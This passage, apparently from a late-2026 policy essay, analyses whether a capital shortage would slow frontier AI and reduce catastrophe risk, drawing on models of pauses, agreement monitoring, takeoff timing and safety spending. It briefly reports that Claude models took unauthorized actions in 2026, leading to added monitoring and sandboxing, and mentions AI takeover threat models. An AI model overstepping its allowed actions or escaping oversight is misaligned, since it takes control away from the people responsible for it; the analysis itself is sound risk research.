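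Anthropic can go longer than OpenAI without new capital. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $567 million, compared with $13.5 billion at OpenAI, according to figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News) reports that the company already held more than $120 billion when it raised a record $81.3 billion by going public in November. Stock investors were therefore still willing to invest in AI when many lenders were not.

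Anthropic's large compute commitments are still a weakness. It can't cancel $441 billion of them, more than twice its cash after the share sale (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

Google and Meta can borrow at rates barely above the US government's, and they can raise large sums by selling shares. Rike and Buchanan report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced an $85 billion share sale and Meta one of $95 billion. Both have other profitable businesses, so they could cut their AI spending sharply and survive.

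Such a cut could cause a capital shortage for everyone else. Schmedders points out that many apparently separate investments depend on the same few technology giants. For example, when S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, it also gave one to the companies that had borrowed to build two of Meta's data centers. If Meta merely planned to spend less, lenders might mark down several such investments at once and refuse to finance new ones.

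Neoclouds' financial trouble can also affect developers that have plenty of money. Anthropic has committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). If either company couldn't finish its data centers, Anthropic would have to find the capacity elsewhere.

### Do careful developers lose ground?

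In late 2026 the order in which developers would slow happened to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. Anthropic had postponed a training run on safety grounds and was also in much better financial shape. But its financial strength came from sales, and a less cautious company with the same sales could have raised money just as easily. By Tully's account, the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year had grown from 950 to 11,900 since September 2025.

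Anthropic also wouldn't necessarily use a stronger position to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to investors to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will limit its speed only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. If OpenAI ran short of money, Anthropic would face less competition from it, but Google and Meta would still be competing with Anthropic and could last longer in a capital shortage.

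Developers that survive the shortage could also keep growing even if the world's total compute didn't. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These five could in principle double their compute by taking over other users' chips. They wouldn't get nearly that much in practice, but if the shortage bankrupted smaller AI companies, the leading developers could still progress almost as fast as before.

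Having fewer frontier developers might make the race somewhat safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the resulting danger. When there are more developers, each one demands a larger reduction in risk before it will accept a month's delay. Total risk also rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculates.

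A bust that removed one of three developers would help much less than a common rule, because the remaining two would still be racing. In the same model, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they agreed to devote the share of compute to capability research that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

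Gan also treats the developers as identical, so the model can't show whether it matters which one fails. It probably matters a lot, because the harm from losing the most careful of three developers could easily outweigh the benefit of a less crowded race. On the other hand, a government would find it easier to negotiate a common rule with two or three companies than with six.

### Would China gain from an American bust?

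Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash would weaken the US lead. American developers would shrink, raise their prices and turn toward military contracts, where the money is more reliable. Chinese developers would suffer less, because their funding comes from a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital. They also concentrate on cheap, openly available models and practical uses, which don't require investors to believe that AI will be revolutionary.

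China could then sell AI to the customers American companies had abandoned, especially in developing countries, where it could build its models into infrastructure projects it already finances. Once a country's hospitals, ports and government offices depended on Chinese AI, switching would be expensive, and Chinese systems would become the standard across much of the world.

Chatham House published this in December 2025 and based it partly on the belief that language models were plateauing. Progress in 2026 has disproved that belief, but the point about funding doesn't depend on it. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, also thinks that China's approach may survive a downturn better than America's. China certainly has less money at stake. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in August 2026 that Chinese AI companies invest about a tenth as much as American hyperscalers.

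China has since had its own bust. According to *China’s AI Bubble Burst* (Baker, 2026), the STAR 50, an index that includes most of the country's AI and technology companies, fell 40 percent in four months, a loss of $480 billion. So Chinese developers can also be hurt by nervous investors. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) said the downturn didn't necessarily threaten China's broader AI ambitions, as one would expect if the state pays for many of them. The fall is too recent to show whether Chinese developers will slow down.

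Chatham House's argument is also mainly about market share. Distance to the frontier matters more than sales for the risk of losing control of a very powerful AI, and a Chinese company could sell cheap AI to half the world while still being months behind the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on their industry.

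### Why a slower leader also slows its followers

The best counter-argument is that followers learn from the leader, so Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Chinese developers read American research, study American products and hire people who know how others solved a problem.

Gan describes this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, whose treatment of an international pause came up earlier in connection with idle compute. The follower's capability *F<sub>B</sub>* advances at the rate

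d*F<sub>B</sub>*/d*t* = *a* + δ(*F* − *F<sub>B</sub>*)

where *F* is the leader's capability and *a* is what the follower achieves through its own research. The second term is diffusion, meaning progress the follower gets from the leader's work. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, so it brings less and less as the follower gets closer.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*. If *a* is constant, the follower catches up after

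*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months. Gan's main calculation lets the follower's own research speed up as its compute grows and its AI improves. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six.

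Gan chose the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time to match judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, then calculated how much diffusion they imply. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lead 58 percent. The leader and follower are generic, so the result shows what could happen between the United States and China if those judgments are about right.

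The constant-speed version can be applied to a case Gan doesn't study, where a bust halves the leader's speed but doesn't affect the follower's own research. After a year, the gap in capability is half as large, but the follower's progress has slowed by about 40 percent because it has less to learn from. The follower is still about six months behind, since the slower leader takes longer to cover the same ground.

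The follower never overtakes the leader in this example, because even at half speed the leader advances faster than the follower could on its own. But if the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. An American bust would therefore leave less time for a deliberate American pause afterward.

### What a coordinated pause requires

If both countries pause together, neither gives up its position. Plan A relies on audits of data centers to check that each country has stopped, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

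A joint pause is better than pausing alone mostly because it can last longer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, and if both pause, it falls to 27 percent. But a leader that pauses alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, while two countries pausing together can continue, and after 24 months the chance falls to 7 percent.

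That last figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, and the other country keeps developing AI with weaker safety research, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. A joint pause does little lasting good unless both countries are also safer when they resume.

### The agreement clock

Each country would be tempted to cheat. Gan assigns illustrative values, the same for both countries, of 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for an open race. A country that secretly advances while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

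Monitoring can change this if it catches a cheater in time. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times per month, and the other country has *w* months in which it can still respond. The cheater escapes discovery with probability *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. If inspectors do find the program, the rival restarts its own and both are back in the race. Complying pays at least as well as cheating when

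2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At that level the inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. It is enough because a failed attempt costs the cheater a lot.

Monitoring also has a financial cost, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives 6.89 months. If the time to respond is shorter than this, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

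During a pause, both countries' AI stays at the same level but their compute keeps growing, so the later a secret program starts, the faster it can move.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | yes |
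| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | no |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for inspections. The gap between the two countries' AI would not visibly change.

Small changes in the assumptions move the month 18.9 date a long way, so it should not be read as a forecast. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

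The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the leader's paused AI. In the same scenario, even if the leader waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated throughout, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

### How a credit crunch would change the clock

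Gan finds that faster compute growth shortens the time the agreement can hold. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. The estimates below for slower compute growth, as in a credit crunch, are inferences from the same equations. They keep the same six-month lag, initial 12-month catch-up time and values countries place on each outcome.

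| Compute in both countries doubles every | The agreement can hold until | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 10.9 | Gan's result |
| 6 months | month 18.9 | Gan's result |
| 12 months | about month 35 | inference |
| 24 months | about month 66 | inference |
| No growth | no limit from this cause | inference |

A worldwide shortage of capital could therefore make a long pause much easier to sustain. On these assumptions, Plan A's five-year pause could last without better monitoring only if compute took about two years to double. The two longer estimates apply to a pause at least that long. The 36-month pause Gan studies would reach its scheduled restart before then.

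The safety benefit of a slowdown depends on whose compute growth slows. The leader has less time to respond as the follower's compute grows. If American builders lost their funding while the Chinese state kept paying for data centers, a secret Chinese program would accelerate as quickly as before.

An American bust could shorten the agreement by narrowing the compute gap between the two countries. A follower that relies less on diffusion and more on its own research catches up sooner. In one of Gan's cases, diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower is then 9.1 months from catching up, and the agreement can hold only until month 8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and needs no diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring.

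A crunch would also slow the growth in inspectors' workload, because fewer new data centers would open. But forced sales would move chips between owners and sometimes between countries, and a buyer planning to cheat could acquire them through a bankrupt company. A government that wanted an agreement after a bust would benefit from recording those sales before negotiations began.

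## Whether the delay comes when it is most useful

Lenders withdraw when they fear losses, regardless of how dangerous AI is at the time. The timing matters because a month of delay can prevent far more harm at one stage of AI development than at another, and near the end of development it can even increase the danger.

If lenders refused loans in autumn 2026, most of the reduction in chip supply would come from late 2027 onward. On the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, that would be too late to slow the automation of AI research much. On slower forecasts, the shortage would arrive in time, but most of the delay would come before AI was very dangerous. The value of the delay would then depend on whether safety research on weaker models still works on stronger ones.

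### Where the danger falls

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, state hazard comes from having a given AI model in use and step hazard from advancing to a stronger one. The total hazard per month is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) d*F*/d*t*] *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *h* is the state hazard at capability *F*, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A pause sets d*F*/d*t* to zero. Step hazard then stops, but the newest model keeps producing state hazard for as long as the pause lasts.

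In Gan's calibration, the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start of an 18-month takeoff to 1.2 a month at the end. At that final rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 2.9 months.

This concentration is an assumption. Gan chose a curve that puts three quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability index. A developer at full speed covers that half in the last three months. Stronger models are probably more dangerous, but nobody knows how steeply the danger rises with capability.

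### What a month of delay is worth

One might expect the best time for a pause to be just before those three months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that it is usually much earlier. If a developer pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done, each month of the pause reduces the total hazard by about

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the state hazard of waiting. At the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual share of compute, *v* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Almost all the danger is still ahead, so new knowledge protects against nearly all of it, and waiting adds little danger because the current model is fairly safe.

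Later, *A* shrinks and *w* grows. The value of a month's pause turns negative at month 15.9, when the developer already has a dangerous model and little left to protect against. The turn comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability research compute into safety, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

Waiting to pause could be better because safety research may be more productive on stronger models, and lessons from weaker ones may stop applying. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its compute from capability research to safety, then follows its original path a year late. In this comparison, the probability of catastrophe without the pause is 75 percent.

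| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works by then | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Probability with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

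Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and then by three percentage points. While waiting, the developer faces months of danger without the protection an earlier pause would have given. When the pause happens matters less here than whether it happens.

A legal limit on monthly risk can make the start date of a pause much more important. Under the assumptions in the last row, if a regulator caps the hazard at 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause satisfies the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the developer learns too little that still applies to the final models, and if it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the cap. A regulator with good information might be able to start a pause within this ten-week window, but a pause caused by a credit shortage would start then only by luck.

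### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for a late pause. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance *x* that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent, the range in which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

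Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can't yet study the system itself. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slower progress as the easy problems run out. The best pause in his model therefore often begins when AGI is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, the best strategy even includes speeding up beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

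By this reasoning, a credit-induced slowdown is badly timed. It would prolong the period before AGI, when safety research is less productive and people keep dying of diseases that AGI might cure. It is also unlikely to produce the pause Bostrom wants, because running a finished model takes far less new capital than building the next one. A developer short of money would have more reason than usual to release its AGI quickly and charge for it.

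The case for speed depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, so his model counts human extinction as no worse than the loss of their remaining years. When he posted the paper online, he said he had originally planned to analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk as well, but had set that aside. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which presents an older timing model, concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, far below many of the risks that are acceptable under Bostrom's model.

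Bostrom's claim about when safety research is most productive doesn't depend on this ethical choice. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept the claim but want a much longer pause.

### The case for stopping early

A late pause works only if somebody recognizes the right moment and can still get developers to stop. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) points out that when progress is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when important events happen. He also expects a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. It may come well before any visible takeover. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

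Developers may also refuse to stop. When Bostrom would have them pause, they would own the most valuable product in history and have rivals close behind. Waiting has risks for a country too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that two rules that slow the leading country late in takeoff, a monthly risk ceiling and a delay on using new models for research, reduce the danger from that country's AI but raise the danger worldwide. The rules give the rival time to catch up at a high level of capability, and Gan assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's.

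If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years, a pause of a few months at the end would also be far too short.

Bostrom would reply that a pause can come too early. If it seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would help more. Amodei's view that alignment research had little to work with in 2023 supports this, but he no longer thinks it is too early. In his first essay on pacing, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among Amodei's principles for legislation a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Such a limit would tie the slowdown to a dangerous capability rather than to a date.

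The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project has argued that extra time is more useful late in AI development than early, but it wants a pause immediately because it thinks the late stage is about to begin.

### How soon AI research might be automated

Forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared actual progress with the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, in which takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, happens during 2027. Progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute to delay it further.

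The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI had already sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by then was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. Their methods give dates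 from February 2027 to mid-2028. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In June, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that he expected superintelligence in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

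Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises two objections that make it more likely that a credit crunch would arrive in time to matter. The first is that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while the next stage may need data from other fields that AI researchers can't produce on their own. The second is that extra compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, automation has contributed less than METR thinks, and progress still depends more on money.

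Recent forecasting errors are a reason not to rely on forecasts of slow AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been slightly too optimistic.

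### Two scenarios for a credit crunch

Suppose the lending squeeze of autumn 2026 worsens and takes about 15 months to affect chip supply. From January 2028 to January 2030, compute would then double every 12 months instead of every six. The estimates below apply Gan's equations to two possible start dates for takeoff and assume that safety research keeps its usual share of compute.

In the fast scenario, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2027 and takeoff would normally end in July 2028. This is close to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, though on the slow side of it. In the slow scenario, the Automated Coder would normally arrive in July 2028, as Kokotajlo expected in April, and takeoff would end in January 2030.

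| | Fast scenario | Slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff without the shortage | January 2027 to July 2028 | July 2028 to January 2030 |
| Takeoff with the shortage | January 2027 to mid-July 2028 | January 2029 to October 2030 |
| Total delay | about 2 weeks | about 9 months |
| Delay within the upper half of the capability index | 12 days | 17 days |
| Probability of catastrophe (75% without the shortage) | 76% | 51% to 70% |

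In the fast scenario, the shortage begins a year into takeoff, when AI is already doing much of the research and only six months remain. The shortage delays the end of takeoff by two weeks. The probability of catastrophe rises very slightly, because dangerous models are in use for a little longer and researchers learn almost nothing more. If chips became scarce three months sooner, the delay would still be only about five weeks. If takeoff ended before 2028, the shortage would come too late to affect it.

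A deliberate pause on the same date would reduce the risk far more. Gan's formula implies that the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 31 percent if the developer stopped capability research for 12 months starting in January 2028, moved the compute it had used for that research into safety, and then followed its original path a year late.

A credit crunch is much more useful in the slow scenario. Compute growth halves six months before the Automated Coder would have arrived, so by the proportional rule those six months of progress take a year. Takeoff then lasts about three months longer. But only 17 of the extra days fall in the most dangerous stretch, so nearly all the benefit has to come from what researchers learn before then.

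The range of 51 to 70 percent depends on how much safety research before takeoff is worth. The lower figure applies if six extra months of it are worth as much as six months during takeoff, and the higher one if they are worth nothing, which might be the case if the models that matter turn out to be very different. Bostrom's account of safety research suggests a value somewhere in between.

If takeoff and the shortage both began in January 2028, the shortage would delay the end of takeoff by about four and a half months. A drop in capital in autumn 2026 could take effect before, during or after the automation of AI research, depending on which forecast is right. Under the most recent forecasts, it is more likely to take effect during or after automation.

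A developer that had to give up rented chips could slow down as early as 2027, but the shortage might end before it had much effect on the industry as a whole. Todd suggests in an online discussion that by the time spending cuts reduce the growth of compute, new advances might have attracted more investment. Capital would then return just as AI was becoming more capable, which is when a safety-minded regulator would most want to slow it down.

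## What companies and funders do with the time gained

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei says that developers "must make wise use of the time we gain." A shortage of capital doesn't oblige anyone to do so, and it leaves developers and donors with less money for safety.

How a developer uses the time can matter more than how long the delay lasts. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 20 percent if the developer spends it on safety research, but only to 63 percent if it spends it serving customers. A company short of cash would probably lean toward serving customers. If it also cut safety research's share of compute by more than about a quarter, that could cancel the whole benefit of the delay.

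### One year, spent in two ways

Gan compares two 12-month pauses in capability research, each starting on its most favorable date. In one, the developer moves the idle research compute into safety, raising safety's share of total compute from 5 to 55 percent. In the other, all compute goes to serving customers, including the 5 percent previously used for safety.

The results differ because the developer learns at different speeds. If safety research has a share *s* of compute, safety knowledge grows at

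*y*(*s*) = 0.5 + 0.5 √(*s*/0.05)

times its usual rate. The first term is what a developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by watching how its released models behave. The second has diminishing returns, so 11 times the usual share makes learning only 2.16 times as fast. With no safety compute at all, learning continues at half speed.

Over a year, the safety pause produces enough knowledge to reduce all later hazard by a factor of about nine, compared with about 1.7 for the customer pause.

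The gap between the two pauses narrows if safety research is less productive. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 54 percent with the safety pause and 69 percent with the customer pause. Some safety research also makes models more capable. If a fifth of the safety compute in effect went to capability research, the chance of catastrophe with the safety pause would be 26 percent instead of 20.

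A developer can also do a lot for safety without slowing down. In a companion paper, Gan considers a developer that takes compute from customers for safety work while capability research continues at full speed. The best plan found gives safety more than a third of compute at first and returns it to 5 percent by the middle of the capability index. Early safety work protects against more of the later danger, and it takes less from customers because the first models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services at the takeoff period's average level, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent.

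| What the developer does | Delay to capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed, with 5 percent of compute for safety | none | 75% |
| Pauses and gives all compute to customers | up to 12 months | 63% |
| Continues at full speed, with extra safety compute early on | none | 51% |
| Pauses and moves research compute into safety | up to 12 months | 20% |

The ranking of the two pauses is more reliable than these percentages because it holds in all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tries.

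A deliberate pause can also waste the time it gains. The AI Futures Project's simplest design, which reserves all compute for outside customers, is the worse of Gan's two pauses. But an inspector can more easily check whether chips are serving customers than whether a research project is about safety. A government that wanted the better pause would have to find a way to tell safety research from other research, or accept that some of the supposed safety work would advance capabilities.

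### What a company short of cash would do

A developer short of cash has a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, who pay for compute. But it also needs better models to keep those customers and attract investors, so it would probably slow capability research without stopping it, and look for savings in work that earns no revenue, such as safety research.

Gan's model doesn't include cash, but its equations show what such savings could do. If a credit squeeze made compute double every 12 months instead of every six throughout takeoff, takeoff would end about four and a half months later. The estimates below are inferences from the equations and assume that capability research keeps its usual half of compute.

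| Safety research's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe without the squeeze | With the squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 75% | 71% |
| 2.5 percent | 82% | 79% |
| None | 94% | 94% |

A capital shortage helps a little if safety research keeps its share of compute, but if that share falls below about 3.7 percent, the developer ends up in more danger than if credit had stayed cheap. The shortage would look even worse if safety research depended on the amount of compute it gets as well as its share, because that amount grows more slowly when chips are scarce.

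Cutting safety compute would save very little money, so a company short of capital would have reason to cut other things first. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, and research is only part of the company's total compute. But outsiders would have trouble noticing a cut, because the estimate relied on employees' best efforts to label their work and Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool.

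A cut to safety research wouldn't break any existing American commitment on compute either. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal safety teams and independent auditors but doesn't specify how much compute safety research should get.

A developer that wanted to protect safety could take the compute from capability research. In Gan's baseline, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of takeoff by about three days. It also removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, because knowledge has longer to accumulate before dangerous models arrive. Taking compute from capability research also doesn't reduce this month's revenue, which helps a company short of cash. But investors may be paying for the next model.

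A company can also save money by releasing models sooner. Delaying a finished model for another month of testing costs its developer a month of sales, while rent and salaries continue. OpenAI's expected cash use in 2026 averages $3.75 billion a month. A company with three years of cash can afford to wait, but one with six months may not survive until its next funding round if a competitor releases first.

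The owners of a company near failure may even prefer a gamble that reduces its expected value. Suppose a developer owes $50 billion and would be worth $40 billion if it tested its next model properly. The shareholders would get nothing. If it rushes the model out, there is a 30 percent chance that the company will be worth $100 billion and a 70 percent chance that it will be worth $10 billion. Its expected value falls to $37 billion, but the shareholders' expected payoff rises from zero to $15 billion, because the lenders bear the loss if the gamble fails. Neither calculation includes harm to the public.

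The temptation to gamble is strongest at companies with a lot of debt. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from shareholders, who lose their own money when a gamble fails. But long compute contracts are much like debt.

### Evidence from other industries

Companies under financial pressure seem to have more accidents. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that American companies had higher injury rates when they had more debt and after their cash flow fell, and lower rates after it rose.

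Indebted companies might be in more dangerous lines of work, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at changes in cash that had little to do with safety, such as a temporary tax cut in 2004 on profits that American companies brought home from abroad. They also found that higher injury rates substantially reduced a company's value. This suggests companies skipped safety spending that would have paid for itself, because they couldn't easily finance it.

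Airlines show a similar pattern. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Airlines had to meet federal safety standards throughout this period, so regulation evidently didn't remove the effect of profitability.

Frontier AI differs from both industries in ways that probably make the temptation stronger. Injuries and plane crashes happen often enough for managers, insurers and regulators to learn which savings cause them, but nobody has such a record for losing control of an AI. An employer also pays for many of its accidents through insurance premiums and lost customers, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the developer.

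However, much of what these studies measure is maintenance, training and equipment, which are expensive in a factory or an airline, while AI safety research is cheap relative to a developer's other spending. The studies are good evidence that financial pressure can lead companies to cut safety budgets, but not of how large the cuts at an AI company would be.

### What AI companies have cut and kept

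Technology companies cut some of their AI ethics work the last time borrowing became more expensive. In early 2023, as interest rates rose, Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules, but lost some of the people who had helped product designers apply them.

Even when capital is plentiful, safety researchers may not get the compute a company has promised them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the responsible team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI had no trouble raising money at the time.

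OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. There is no sign that a lack of money caused their departures, but a company that has lost experienced safety staff may benefit less from a pause.

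Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed that pause. In her view, pacing means that developers take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios adds that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. A credit squeeze could do the most harm to deliberate restraint through this pressure, because a company that has to show investors growth by the end of the quarter can't easily base its schedule on safety tests.

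Anthropic told investors in a filing that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. It did this while customers wanted more compute than it could supply, so it gave up growth but was in no danger of running out of cash. Nobody has yet seen how it would behave in a bust.

### The staff Anthropic moved

Anthropic's pause in some of its AI training shows how quickly a developer can turn a slowdown into safety work if it wants to. The company paused training in some environments after its Claude models took unauthorized actions in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed computer systems where models are supposed to stay during tests.

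It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, switched to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had security goals, and its work ended when it met them rather than on a fixed date.

A second transfer happened in November, when Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, but doesn't give a figure.

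The first of the two transfers followed incidents, while Amodei says that no incident prompted the second. The November transfer also seems to involve more researchers who were improving model capabilities. Moving these researchers to safety slows capability work as well as speeding up safety work, and it affects the pace of AI more than moving product engineers does.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and been about to start the later stages of training anyway. A third commenter replies that employees would probably expose such a public sham. How many people moved and how long they stay would be better evidence than the delay itself.

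A company in financial trouble could in principle copy these transfers. At an assumed $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost $150 million, about 0.1% of the cash Anthropic held before it went public. The larger sacrifice is that customers go without some features and models arrive later. Anthropic could accept that because it had money and fast-growing sales. In a bust, a company would more likely tell the same 150 engineers to ship something that sells, or lay them off.

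### Safety funding that depends on AI stocks

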